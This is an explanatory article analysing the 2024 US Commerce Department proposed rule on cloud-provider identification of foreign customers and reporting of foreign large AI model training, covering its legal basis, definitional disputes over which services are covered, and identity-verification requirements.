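# The 2024 US Commerce Department proposed rule on cloud customer identification and AI training reports

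## What the proposed rule is and where it came from

On 29 January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (the Department) proposed regulations that would make American cloud companies find out who their foreign customers are. The companies would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer trains a large artificial intelligence (AI) model on their machines. The Department acted through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls. Its proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would add a new subpart D to part 7 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule would carry out parts of two executive orders, signed by President Donald Trump in January 2021 (the 2021 cyber order) and President Joe Biden in October 2023 (the 2023 AI order).

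### Rented servers

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the rental of basic computing resources, such as processing, storage and networking. The provider owns and maintains the hardware, and the customer chooses what software to install, including the operating system. The customer may rent a whole physical computer or a "virtual" machine, one of several that share a physical computer. Most other online services don't let customers run their own software. Someone with a webmail account, for example, also uses another company's servers but cannot install a program on them. The Department of Commerce has not always kept to this distinction. In its press release *Commerce Department Seeks Input in Development of Cyber Rules* (2021), it used IaaS as another name for cloud computing in general, which also includes finished software that customers use over the internet.

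In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, Trump (2021) described the government's worry about foreign attackers who rent US servers to steal intellectual property and sensitive data or to attack critical infrastructure. Officials who want to know who rented a server have to go through legal process to get the records. By the time they have them, the attacker has often destroyed the evidence and easily moved to another rented server.

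Resellers make users harder to trace. A foreign company can open an account with a US provider and resell the computing to its own customers. The US provider knows the reseller, but the reseller may never have asked who its customers are, so a court order served on the US provider may produce only the reseller's name. In the preamble to the proposed rule, the Department said this arrangement also makes it harder for the government to identify the victims of an attack and help them defend their networks.

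On the day of the 2021 cyber order, National Security Advisor Robert O'Brien (2021) said that abuse of US IaaS had played a role in "every cyber incident during the last four years", including the intrusions at the security firm FireEye and the software company SolarWinds. He offered no evidence in the statement for this sweeping claim, so it doesn't establish how much of the world's hacking runs through rented American servers.

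By 2024 large computing clusters could be rented too, and the Department was also worried that foreign attackers could use them to train AI models that would assist or automate their attacks. It described this as a possibility, whereas it said the misuse of rented servers had already happened.

### What the two orders told the Secretary of Commerce to do

Trump signed Executive Order 13984, a cybersecurity order, on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose two sets of regulations.

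The first would require US providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an IaaS account, and to keep records. The order listed what the records had to cover:

- name, address and national identification number
- means and source of payment, such as a card number or a virtual currency wallet
- email address and telephone contact
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which the customer uses or administers the account, with the date and time of each access

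The regulations also had to avoid unduly burdening providers and had to let the Secretary exempt those that follow good security practices against abuse.

The second set concerned what the order calls special measures, which would let the Secretary prohibit cloud accounts or attach conditions to them. The Secretary could use these measures if a foreign country has a significant number of people who sell or obtain US IaaS for malicious cyber activity, or if a particular foreign person has shown a pattern of doing so.

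Biden revoked many of the orders Trump issued late in his term but kept this one after a series of large-scale cyberattacks, according to Nextgov's *Commerce Seeks Comment to Implement Trump Cybersecurity Order on Logging Foreign Actors* (2021). Nextgov also reported that some observers linked resellers to an attack on Microsoft's Office 365 software. The order's 180-day deadline passed in July 2021, and the proposal came about thirty months later.

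Biden signed the 2023 AI order, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register (2023) printed it two days later. Section 4.2(c) to (e) deals with cloud accounts. Within 90 days, the Secretary of Commerce was to propose that US cloud providers tell the Department about any foreign person who does business with them to train a large AI model whose abilities might serve malicious cyber activity. Providers would also have to cut off any foreign reseller that did not send them the same reports about its own customers. Within 180 days, the Secretary was to propose that providers make their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign account holders. The order's list of records for resellers closely follows the 2021 list but omits the national identification number.

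Biden left the Secretary of Commerce to define which models would be covered. Until the Secretary did so, a model would qualify if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and ran on a single-site cluster with very fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at full theoretical speed, would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

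The 90-day deadline in the 2023 AI order fell on Sunday 28 January 2024. The Department filed its proposal with the Federal Register on the Friday before, and the Register published it on the Monday. The timing suggests this deadline, more than the older one that had long expired, prompted the Department to issue the whole proposal. Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

### The emergency statute behind both orders

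Both orders delegate power that the President already holds under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), whereas agencies usually get their power to regulate from a statute that Congress wrote for the purpose. IEEPA, enacted in 1977, lets a President who declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest.

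The national emergency behind both orders dates from 1 April 2015, when President Barack Obama declared it in Executive Order 13694 in response to malicious cyber activity from abroad. It was still in effect when the proposed rule came out. Visual Compliance's *Notice of March 26 2024* (2024) reproduces part of the notice that continued it that spring. Trump presented the 2021 cyber order as a further step under the 2015 emergency, and President Biden tied the cloud provisions of the 2023 AI order to the same emergency in a letter to Congress on 30 October 2023. Each order gave the Secretary all the powers that IEEPA gives the President, to the extent the task required.

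The Department also proposed to rely on IEEPA for civil and criminal penalties, noting in the preamble that the 2021 cyber order specifies none. The legal authority citation in the regulatory text lists the 2021 cyber order and a 2019 order on technology supply chains but omits the 2023 AI order, even though section 7.300 includes that order among those the subpart would implement.

### From questions to a proposal

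A US agency that wants early advice may publish an advance notice with questions for the public before it drafts a rule. It then publishes a proposed rule for public comment. After that, it can issue a final rule, revise the draft and propose it again, or abandon it. Only a final rule, not a proposed one, creates duties, and these generally take effect no sooner than 30 days after publication (60 for significant rules).

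The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), the source for these steps, also describes the two parts of a proposed rule. In the preamble, the agency explains its proposal and asks for comments. The regulatory text is the wording that would enter the Code of Federal Regulations. The two parts of this proposal do not always match, and where they differ, the regulatory text, not the preamble, would become law.

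The Department of Commerce began by issuing an advance notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), on 24 September 2021. In it, the Department asked fifteen numbered questions, many with several parts, and allowed a month for answers. The 2021 cyber order and the proposed rule have the same title as the notice.

Several of the questions concerned the scheme's weak points. The Department asked whether a provider could check foreigners without, in practice, checking everybody. Because attackers can get hold of fake names and government documents, it also asked whether watching accounts over time would be better than concentrating on the moment of opening. Other questions covered how European and Californian privacy law would affect the records, and whether the rules should reach the foreign subsidiaries of US companies. The Department also asked how the cloud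 business differs from industries with similar rules, citing the Treasury's customer due diligence and special measure regulations against money laundering. The Bureau of Industry and Security drew a similar comparison when it announced the proposal in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), noting that "know your customer" requirements already exist elsewhere and that the proposal would bring them to cloud infrastructure.

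The Department received 21 comments. Its summary refers to commenters as "many", "some" and "others", without counts or names, so it is hard to judge how much support each view had. Commenters generally favoured identity checks, though some thought the checks would fail because capable attackers know how to get around them. Most expected the rules to burden providers. Commenters also reported that providers collect no uniform set of data before opening an account, but normally ask for an email address and a means of payment.

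The comments' clearest influence was on how providers would verify identity. Some commenters had asked for a risk-based approach, in which each provider fits its checks to its own products and customers, and the Department adopted one. Each provider would write its own Customer Identification Program (CIP), which would have to include certain elements, and would have to reach "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". The proposed rule does not require any single method of checking.

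The Department also dropped national identification numbers, which the 2021 cyber order lists among the records that providers must keep. It explained in the preamble that, based on public feedback, it believed verifying the numbers would be unduly burdensome and was not necessary to establish identity. Its best justification for departing from the order is probably the order's own instruction to avoid undue burdens.

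The commenters who addressed foreign subsidiaries agreed that covering them would exceed the order. The Department accepted this and wrote in the preamble that a foreign subsidiary of a US provider does not count as a US provider.

The commenters disagreed on other issues. Many hoped that providers with good security practices would be exempt from the new costs, while some wanted no exemptions, arguing that any gap would defeat the rule's purpose. The Department kept an exemption but required providers to apply for it. On special measures, some commenters warned that the threat alone would drive foreign customers to non-American clouds, and others doubted that the measures would work. A third group asked the Department to build on existing procedures, such as those of the Treasury office that runs US sanctions. The Department kept the measures, as the order required, and said it had looked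 to the sanctions procedures when drafting them.

None of the twenty-one comments on the 2021 advance notice could have addressed the AI training reports, because the AI order wasn't issued until 2023. In the notice, Commerce had asked what it would cost providers to track customers through resellers. It held no similar preliminary round for the reporting duty, and the public first had a chance to comment on the terms of that duty in 2024.

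### The layout of the proposed subpart

Subpart D has eleven sections. Section 7.300 gives the purpose and 7.301 the definitions. Section 7.302 sets out the CIP, specifying what information providers must collect from foreign customers, how they must verify it, and how long they must keep it. Section 7.303 extends the same checks to foreign resellers. Section 7.304 would require providers to certify their programs to the Department every year, and 7.305 would let the Department inspect them. Section 7.306 exempts providers that run an approved program to detect and deter abuse. Section 7.307 covers special measures against foreign countries and persons, and 7.308 covers the reports on AI training. Section 7.309 lists the prohibited acts and their penalties, and 7.310 gives an address where anyone may report a violation.

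The main dates up to the close of comments are these:

- **1 April 2015:** Obama declares the national emergency over foreign malicious cyber activity.
- **19 January 2021:** Trump signs the 2021 cyber order.
- **24 September 2021:** The Department publishes the advance notice.
- **25 October 2021:** Comments on the advance notice close.
- **2022:** The Department's technology supply chain program, which handles the cloud rules, becomes part of BIS. The docket number, DOC-2021-0007, stays the same, but the proposed rule carries a new regulatory identifier, 0694-AJ35.
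- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs the 2023 AI order.
- **29 January 2024:** The Department publishes the proposed rule.
- **29 April 2024:** Comments on the proposed rule close.

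## Deciding whether a service and its seller are covered

The proposed rule's central duty, in Section 7.302, would require each "U.S. IaaS provider of U.S. IaaS products" to keep a written Customer Identification Program. The duty would apply only if the service is an IaaS product and the seller is a US person whose product has a tie to the United States. Commenters argued mostly about the first condition, because the Department described the services more broadly in the preamble than it defined them in the regulatory text.

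### What makes a service an IaaS product

The Bureau of Industry and Security took its definition, in section 7.301, from the 2021 cyber order. It has two conditions, and a service must meet both:

- The service provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources".
- The customer can use it to "deploy and run software that is not predefined, including operating systems and applications".

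On its own, the first condition would cover almost every online service, since even a webmail provider stores messages and processes searches for its users. The second condition mostly determines which services are covered, and it excludes webmail. But the Department defined neither "software" nor "predefined", and coverage depends heavily on what "predefined" means.

The Department added that the provider typically looks after most of the hardware, while the customer controls the operating system, the storage and any applications. Because of the word "typically", this reads more like a description than a third condition.

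The definition also covers free and trial offerings. It applies whether a service is "managed", meaning the provider handles some of the configuration or maintenance, or "unmanaged", meaning the provider only keeps the machine available. It includes both virtual servers and whole physical machines, known as "bare-metal" servers.

The definition uses the term "consumer", which isn't limited to private individuals. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) took the term to include businesses, and BSA (2024), a software industry group, pointed out that governments can be customers too.

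The customer's purpose doesn't matter either. The Consumer Choice Center's *Commerce Comment Letter CCC on Required KYC for Cloud Customers* (2024) warned that the rule would reach services on which people keep private documents and photos or run Bitcoin nodes, the computers that maintain the currency's transaction record. This is correct for rented servers, because the regulatory text has no exception for personal use. A person who installs photo-storage software on a rented server is using an IaaS product, even though a person who uploads the same photos to a ready-made storage service is not, because nobody can run a program there.

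The definition requires that the customer be able to run a program, not just store it. Plain file storage sold separately therefore falls outside the definition, even though storage is one of the resources named in the first condition. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition, 2024), whose members include cloud providers, web hosts and domain registrars, nevertheless thought that even the ready-made photo folder might qualify, since people could store their own software in it.

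The Center for Democracy & Technology compared the proposed definition to the definition of a "remote computing service" in the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy statute. That term covers computer storage or processing offered to the public. The two definitions overlap heavily, but the statute has no condition about running software, so it includes storage services that the proposed definition leaves out.

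### The services named only in the preamble

In the preamble, the Department called its definition "expansive". It wrote that the definition takes in every offering where customers contract for access to hardware that they do not manage or control themselves, and it gave three examples:

- **Content delivery networks (CDNs)** keep copies of a website's content on many servers, so that each visitor can load it from one nearby.
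- **Proxy services** pass internet traffic along on a user's behalf, which can hide where it came from.
- **Domain name resolution services** turn a website's name into the numerical address that computers use to find it.

The Department left out domain name registration, the service through which a customer reserves a name. It reasoned that the registrar supplies no processing, storage, network or other basic computing resource.

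That reasoning uses only the first half of the definition. The Department did not explain how customers of the three included services could run their own software. Its hardware test is also too broad. Webmail users don't control the servers either, so the test would cover webmail and practically every other program people use over the internet.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the preamble appeared to directly contradict the regulatory text. It wrote that a CDN's customers choose which content to copy but cannot run applications or operating systems on the network in any meaningful way. Any application in the content is there for the website's visitors to use. This seems right for a network that only stores and delivers files.

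The argument is weaker for companies that sell more than delivery. Cloudflare wrote in *A return to US net neutrality rules?* that it offers both a content delivery network and a platform where developers deploy their own work. The definition applies to each product or service, so the rule could cover one of a company's products but not another. The Department didn't address what happens when a customer gets both through a single account.

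Industry usage doesn't settle the matter. *Comments of Nick Merrill & Tejas N. Narechania* (2023), a submission to the Federal Trade Commission, calls CDNs a type of infrastructure as a service. In a submission to the UK competition authority, Cloudflare asked for "Network as a Service" to be placed in the same category. The Department's examples are therefore not unusual, but neither submission used a definition that requires the customer to run its own software.

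Proxies raise a similar difficulty, and the word "proxy" is vague. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition feared that the term might include virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's traffic and send it through the provider's servers. VPN customers can choose settings such as the server's location, but they cannot install anything. The fear was reasonable, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had listed VPN products among US IaaS products in its 2021 advance notice.

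There is a security case for covering VPNs. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, observed that attackers commonly hide behind temporary infrastructure, including VPN connections and pay-as-you-go storage and computing. Voci was arguing that identity checks would fail against such people, but the observation also shows why the Department might want to cover more than rented servers. Against covering VPNs, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition stressed that people living under repressive governments rely on them for privacy and would have to identify themselves to keep using them. Both arguments concern what the rule should cover, and neither shows that customers run software on a VPN.

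The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected to the Department's distinction between domain name resolution and registration, saying the two are functionally connected. It asked the Department to confirm that a registrar wouldn't become an IaaS provider by including resolution in its service. The distinction makes some sense under the first condition, because resolution requires working servers and a network to answer address queries, while registration is mostly record-keeping. It makes no difference under the second condition, because neither service lets the customer run software.

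Some commenters wanted a wide scope. TorrentFreak's *MPA Wants Cryptocurrency Exchanges To Help Identify Online Pirates* described the 2021 cyber order as welcome news for the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the film studios' trade group. Copyright holders often complain that anonymous operators of pirate sites use American registrars, hosting companies, CDNs and proxies. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, the MPA had argued in the same docket that the definition covered all domain registration, online advertising and payment processing.

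That reading has little support in the text. An advertising or payment service doesn't let its customers run whatever software they like. The proposed rule is also aimed at malicious cyber-enabled activity, which it defines as an attempt to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or the information on them. Streaming a pirated film may break other laws, but it doesn't obviously fit that definition.

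Since only the regulatory text would have become law, a CDN that just stores and delivers content would have had a good argument that it had no duties under the rule. It might not have relied on that argument, but the reason would have been caution: the Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected the threat of civil and criminal penalties to push responsible companies towards the broad reading.

Moving the three examples into the regulatory text would have removed the mismatch between the two parts, but not the conflict with the 2021 cyber order, the source of the software condition.

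The statute may also limit which services the rule can cover. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* argued that including CDNs, proxies and resolution services would conflict with IEEPA, which does not let the President regulate the cross-border movement of information, directly or indirectly, whatever the format or medium. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition made the same argument and added that identity checks would raise the cost of serving foreigners.

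The objection is stronger for services that exist to move information than for virtual servers, which people rent largely for computation. But a customer who passes an identity check can still send any information it wants. Neither group cited a court decision that treated such a check as regulating information, and CCIA did not propose a replacement definition.

CCIA also warned that providers would have to withdraw many of the free security services they offer small businesses and civil society groups. One of its examples was protection against denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a website with traffic. Companies often provide this protection by placing a proxy in front of the site. The preamble would cover such a service even when it is free, but the regulatory text probably wouldn't cover it at all.

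### Platforms and finished software

The cloud industry usually distinguishes infrastructure from two other kinds of service. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider supplies the operating system and programming tools, and the customer supplies an application. With software as a service (SaaS), the provider also supplies the application.

Some commenters on the 2021 advance notice asked the Department to exclude both, while many others wanted the broadest possible interpretation. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported the disagreement in the preamble and wrote that the proposal reflected its consideration of all relevant comments. It did not say which side it took, and the definition mentions neither term.

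BSA, whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, read the regulatory text as excluding both platforms and finished programs. It reasoned that customers of either use software the provider has supplied, which makes the software predefined. It applied the same reasoning to "serverless" services, where the customer supplies code and the provider runs it on demand.

The reading fits finished software well. *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, a commentary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, also interpreted the definition as excluding companies that offer business services or spreadsheets in the cloud. But it cautioned that the Department had suggested wider coverage elsewhere in the notice.

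BSA's argument is much less convincing for platforms. Even if the platform is predefined, the application that the customer writes and runs on it is not, and the text expressly names applications. Serverless services are even harder to exclude on this ground, because running the customer's code is the whole service.

The best support for BSA's position is the sentence saying that customers typically control the operating system, which platform customers don't do. But the proposed rule also includes managed services, where the provider takes over part of the technical work, and this weakens BSA's position. The Department gave no test for when a managed server becomes a platform, so the text doesn't settle whether managed platforms are covered.

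BSA asked for an explicit exclusion for platform services offered "primarily" so that customers can use the provider's integrated tools and applications. That wording would settle many cases in the industry's favor, but companies and regulators could still disagree about a platform that customers use mainly to run their own code. BSA argued that predefined software poses a low risk, which does not address the concern about customers who bring their own software. The exclusion would also affect the AI training reports, since a customer can train a model through a managed platform without administering a server.

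The Internet Infrastructure Coalition worried that the rule could cover blogs and other everyday services. If "not predefined" means only that the user supplied the material, a blogging platform might have to identify foreign bloggers. The group suggested two narrower definitions.

The first would limit "software" to applications able to execute code that could harm other systems and networks. This would help a company that only hosts text and pictures. It would change nothing for a virtual server, because the customer can install any code on it, including harmful code.

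The second suggestion would count software as "not predefined" only if the customer had complete control over its contents and capabilities. Choosing from the provider's templates, scripts or modules wouldn't be enough. This deals well with blogs and proxies and is probably the more useful of the two. But a customer who writes an application for a managed platform still depends on components that the provider supplies, so the provider could argue that no customer ever has complete control. A definition based on whether customers can run code they wrote or chose themselves would avoid that loophole and still leave out ordinary blogs.

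Other groups paid less attention to the boundary of coverage. SIIA, another software industry association, called the proposal's definitions overly broad. NetChoice (2024), which represents online businesses, did not challenge the definition of IaaS and asked the Department to focus on the highest-risk contexts. Voci wanted the Department to drop the identification requirement or, failing that, to vary it by a provider's size, complexity, products and risk, using the Census Bureau's industry codes as a starting point.

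Tiers might reduce the work for companies the rule covers, but a CDN could not use them to determine whether it was covered. The industry codes wouldn't help much either. The code that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition considered the closest match groups computing infrastructure with data processing and web hosting, and it classifies whole businesses rather than the individual services they sell.

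### What makes a seller a U.S. provider

A company whose service is an IaaS product would then apply the second test, which combines two definitions in section 7.301. A U.S. IaaS provider is a U.S. person that offers any IaaS product. A U.S. IaaS product is one owned by a U.S. person or operated on US territory. "U.S. person" includes citizens, lawful permanent residents, entities organized under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States.

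The proposed rule applies its ownership and operation test to the product, not the company. In *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, the law firm Crowell & Moring applies it to the company, saying that an organization would count as US-based if a US person owned it or if it operated in the United States. On the firm's reading, a German company would be a US provider merely because it had an American owner. Under the rule's text, it would be one only if it was itself located in the United States.

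A seller can also meet the definition of a U.S. IaaS provider even though its product isn't covered. Suppose a US company sells access to servers in Frankfurt that a German company owns and runs. The seller is a U.S. IaaS provider because it is a U.S. person offering an IaaS product. But the product is neither American-owned nor operated in the United States, so the general duty in section 7.302(a) doesn't apply to it.

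The proposed rule is inconsistent about including the condition about the product. In section 7.304, on certifications, paragraph (a) requires "each U.S. IaaS provider" to certify and omits the condition, while paragraphs (e) and (f), on foreign resellers, include it. The difference probably arose because the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced "U.S. IaaS providers" early in the preamble as shorthand for the longer phrase. If so, the drafters meant the same companies throughout, but the regulatory text defines the shorter term separately and more broadly.

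A US company can be a provider without owning any servers, since the Department explained in the preamble that US resellers of US IaaS products are providers too. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that this ignored how companies sell computing, because the owner of the hardware may know only the reseller, which guards its customer list as a business asset.

The regulatory text partly answers the objection for a chain of US companies. It defines a customer as the person who contracts with the provider for an account, so the hardware owner's customer is the reseller, and the reseller has to check its own customers. But in the preamble, the Department wrote that an account opened by a US person would not need verification unless, among other things, the holder resold some of it to a foreign person. It did not make clear whether the hardware owner or the reseller would then do the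 checking.

Section 7.301 defines a reseller as a person with a reseller account, meaning an account set up to supply IaaS products that the holder will offer to others, although the Internet Infrastructure Coalition claimed that the proposal never defines the term. The definition should exclude a company that rents servers to run a résumé website where visitors can upload files, because the visitors get a website rather than an IaaS product. The Coalition had asked the Department to confirm essentially this, and the Department could easily have added a sentence doing so.

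#### Foreign subsidiaries

A US company's foreign branch is part of the company and remains a U.S. person. As commenters had asked, the Department's preamble excluded foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies organized under another country's law.

The preamble flatly excludes foreign subsidiaries. The regulatory text does not mention subsidiaries, but it usually produces the same result, because a company organized abroad is a U.S. person only if it is located in the United States. A foreign subsidiary with an American office might count as a U.S. person under that text, despite the preamble.

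The exclusion could let a US cloud company avoid identifying foreign customers by serving them through a subsidiary that runs its own data center abroad. If the subsidiary instead held an account with its parent and resold the parent's computing, it would seem to be a foreign reseller, and the parent would have to make it check its customers' identities. The Department didn't say whether an arrangement within one corporate group counts as an account for this purpose.

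### Applying the tests to seven cases

The answers in the table are based on the regulatory text, with a note wherever the preamble suggests a different answer. The seller in the first five cases is a US company.

| Case | Is it an IaaS product? | Is the seller a U.S. provider of a U.S. product? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual server | Yes. The customer can install its own software. | Yes | Inside the rule |
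| Free trial of a virtual server | Yes. The text names trials. | Yes | Inside the rule |
| CDN that only stores and delivers content | Probably not under the text. Yes under the preamble. | Yes, if the service qualifies | Probably outside, but disputed |
| Managed platform for customers' own applications | Unclear. The customer runs its own application but does not control the operating system. | Yes, if the service qualifies | Unsettled |
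| Web-based email | No. The user cannot run other software. The preamble's hardware test, taken literally, would include it. | Does not arise | Outside the rule |
| US provider's foreign subsidiary, renting out its own virtual servers abroad | Yes | No. The subsidiary is not a U.S. person, and the preamble excludes it. | Outside the rule |
| Foreign company renting out its own servers in Virginia, with no US entity | Yes, and it is a U.S. product because it operates in the United States. | Only if the company counts as "located in the United States" | Unsettled |

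The Virginia case depends on the meaning of "located", which the Department did not define. If the company has an office and staff in Virginia as well as servers, it is plausibly a person located in the United States and so a U.S. provider. If it has only servers there and runs them from abroad, the better reading is probably that it is not located in the United States.

A US data center that rents floor space and power to a foreign hosting company probably isn't covered, because the company brings its own computers and the data center isn't selling it the use of any. If the company rented its servers from a US provider instead, it would be a foreign reseller, and the provider would have to require identity checks. By owning the machines, the company might avoid the checks altogether, even though an attacker who rented one would be using a server in the United States.

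## Identifying and verifying foreign customers

The Customer Identification Program (CIP) is modeled on banking rules. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required banks and some other financial companies to collect and verify their customers' identities, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) explained.

In section 7.302, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that cloud providers run customer identification programs. A provider would have to determine which customers are foreign, collect specified details from them, verify their identities, keep records, and check again from time to time. The program would have to suit the provider's size, products and risks. A company that only resells another US provider's computing could adopt that provider's program, if the provider agreed, instead of writing its own. In the preamble, the Department said it expected to require compliance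 within a year of publishing a final rule.

### Sorting Americans from foreigners

Providers can't identify foreign customers without asking every potential customer for information. Section 7.302(d)(1) therefore calls for procedures to determine whether each potential customer, and each of its beneficial owners, is a U.S. person. If they all are, the rule wouldn't apply to an account opened for that customer's use. The provider would have to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claims to be a U.S. person.

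The preamble and the regulatory text differ on how much information an American customer would have to provide. In the preamble, the Department wrote that the minimum data requirements would cover all prospective customers. The regulatory text requires the full list only from foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. Everyone else would have to supply some identifying information, but each provider would choose what to ask for. A provider might ask only for a name, a billing address and a signed declaration, if it could defend those as a "sound basis" for its decision. Crowell & Moring's summary, in which providers would "track all customer identities" and verify the foreign ones, is closer to the preamble.

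The proposed rule is also inconsistent about whether providers must verify U.S. customers. One paragraph exempts an account once the provider "determines" that the customer and its owners are U.S. persons, but a later paragraph exempts it if the provider "verifies" this, using the same methods as for foreigners. The Department wrote in the preamble that providers would not have to verify a U.S. person's account unless it gained a foreign beneficial owner or the holder resold some of it to a foreigner. A provider worried about penalties would probably follow the stricter paragraph and verify everyone.

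Industry groups predicted that the rule would affect American customers as well as foreign ones. BSA wrote that companies would have to check all their customers to find the foreign ones, which would include evaluating documents in different languages by hand. CCIA saw no way to comply without collecting and keeping everyone's personal information, and the Consumer Choice Center expected providers to log every user's location. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that providers would have to verify every customer and owner "in order to be certain" of compliance. That overstates the duty, because the proposed rule requires due diligence and a reasonable belief, which fall well short of certainty. But the groups were right that Americans could no longer open these cloud accounts anonymously.

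CCIA and the Coalition also objected that IEEPA, which covers transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, does not let the Department regulate a sale between an American provider and an American customer. Both relied on *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, a 1981 Supreme Court case about Americans' legal claims against Iran. That case did not involve identity checks, and a court might accept asking every customer a few questions as a necessary part of regulating foreign accounts. The Department would find it harder to defend the preamble's version, in which Americans supply the full list.

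The Department asked for comments on whether its list would let providers tell foreigners from others, and whether it should require secure deletion of data from accounts that only U.S. persons own and use. CCIA expected companies to keep the data anyway in case of an audit. This seems likely, because the Department doesn't explain in the proposed rule how a provider that had deleted the data could show an inspector that it had sorted its customers correctly.

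### Looking behind companies

Many cloud customers are companies, and a company's place of registration shows little about who runs it. Providers would therefore also have to identify each customer's beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or who own or control at least 25 percent of it. The Department did not define "substantial control", which any number of people might exercise, and asked for comments on the term's meaning.

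The Department gave a weak reason for including owners. It noted that the 2021 cyber order requires verification of foreign persons who obtain accounts and defines a person as an individual or an entity. This shows that a company can be a customer, but not that a shareholder has obtained the company's account. A stronger reason would be that a foreign attacker could otherwise avoid the checks by forming a company in the United States.

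According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, cloud providers rarely ask about beneficial owners now, and many customers regard the information as commercially sensitive. The Coalition wrote that even for a listed company, public records show only the direct shareholders. The definition of a beneficial owner also includes people who control a stake through another company, so a provider might have to trace ownership through at least one more layer.

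BSA objected that providers would have to search for ownership information regardless of a customer's size or industry, even if its shares trade publicly. The proposed rule has no exceptions based on size, industry or public listing. It has none for governments either, though BSA suggested exempting lower-risk governments. A foreign ministry has no shareholders, but its minister presumably exercises substantial control over it. Read literally, the rule could require a ministry that rents a server to supply the minister's personal details.

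Some of the required details are also poorly suited to beneficial owners. The proposed rule requires the same information from a foreign beneficial owner as from a foreign customer, including a means of payment and the IP addresses used to reach the account, but an investor who holds 30 percent of a company may never pay for its servers or log in to them.

The Coalition proposed that a provider should satisfy the ownership requirement for a foreign company by asking for the information in good faith at least twice, during and after sign-up, and again each year. This would protect providers when customers don't answer, but it would also let a company that wants to conceal its owners keep its account by not replying.

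### A subsidiary, a part-owner and a student

A customer needs to meet only one part of the U.S. person definition, which produces some unexpected results.

A US company's subsidiary that is organized under French law and located only in France is a foreign customer, because it is a separate company from its American parent. The provider would have to collect the full list from the subsidiary and verify its identity. The parent can't be a beneficial owner, since only individuals can, so the provider would look for people who control the subsidiary or hold a large enough stake in it through the parent.

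The parent could instead open the account in its own name and let the subsidiary use it. The customer would then be American, but the text exempts only an account "opened for use by that U.S. person", and the user would be French. The Department didn't address this arrangement.

A Delaware company, by contrast, is a U.S. person wherever its owners live. But if an individual abroad who is not a U.S. person owns 30 percent of it, which is above the 25 percent threshold, the company has a foreign beneficial owner and loses its exemption. Under the regulatory text, the provider would have to collect the listed details from that owner and verify them. The verification paragraph refers to "beneficial owners," not just foreign ones, so an American who owned the other 70 percent might also have to prove their identity.

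The proposed rule is less clear about whether the provider would have to verify the Delaware company itself. The text requires providers to verify foreign customers, and this one is American. In the preamble, however, the Department treated the addition of a foreign beneficial owner as a reason to verify the customer. An individual's stake of only 20 percent, without substantial control, would not trigger any of these checks.

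The definition of a U.S. person includes anyone located in the United States, so a foreign student in Ohio qualifies regardless of passport or visa. The provider would need enough information to establish the student's location, and could then treat the account as a U.S. person's. Sorting customers only by passport would misclassify this student, while sorting them only by address would misclassify an American citizen living in Berlin. The student would become a foreign customer after moving home, and perhaps during a summer visit home, because the Department did not define "located".

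The Internet Infrastructure Coalition suggested a simple test for products that aren't sold mainly to individuals and smaller businesses. A provider could treat a customer as a U.S. person if the customer signed up from a U.S. IP address, gave a U.S. billing address or certified that it was a U.S. person. The provider would not have to ask such a customer about beneficial owners, so it would not need to check the Delaware company any further.

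The test would work for both the student and the citizen in Berlin, but it would also work for an attacker who signs up through an American proxy. The Coalition itself pointed out that attackers can hide their location this way. Requiring two of the three signals would make deception somewhat harder and still spare most Americans a document check.

### The details foreign customers must supply

Before opening an account, a provider would have to obtain the following from each foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner:

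- **Name:** an individual's full legal name, or every name under which a business operates or has operated.
- **Address:** a home or business street address, or a company's principal place of business, together with the places from which the customer will use the service. A company would also have to state where it is organized and name its beneficial owners.
- **Payment:** the means and source, such as a card number, account number, transaction identifier or virtual currency wallet.
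- **Contact details:** an email address and telephone information.
- **IP addresses:** those used to access or administer the account, with the date and time of each access or administrative action.

An individual without a street address may give an Army or Fleet Post Office box, even though the list is for foreigners and those boxes serve the US military.

The Department believed that many providers already collect this information. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, a law firm's commentary, concluded that for many companies the requirements go beyond current practice. Both statements could be true, since "many" could describe different companies in each. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said that sign-up systems generally gather what a provider needs for payments and invoices. Companies didn't build them to examine identity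 documents or compare a customer's live image with a photograph.

Microsoft also asked the Department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", Friedman (2024) reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*.

#### Places of use

BSA asked the Department to drop the requirement to record where a customer will use the service. It argued that people can reach a rented server from anywhere, and that one customer may use the service from dozens of places at once. This is a good objection to collecting street addresses, but it is weaker if the provider may list only countries, which the text doesn't rule out because it refers only to "location(s)". Even if countries are enough, a customer would have to predict where it will use the service when it signs up.

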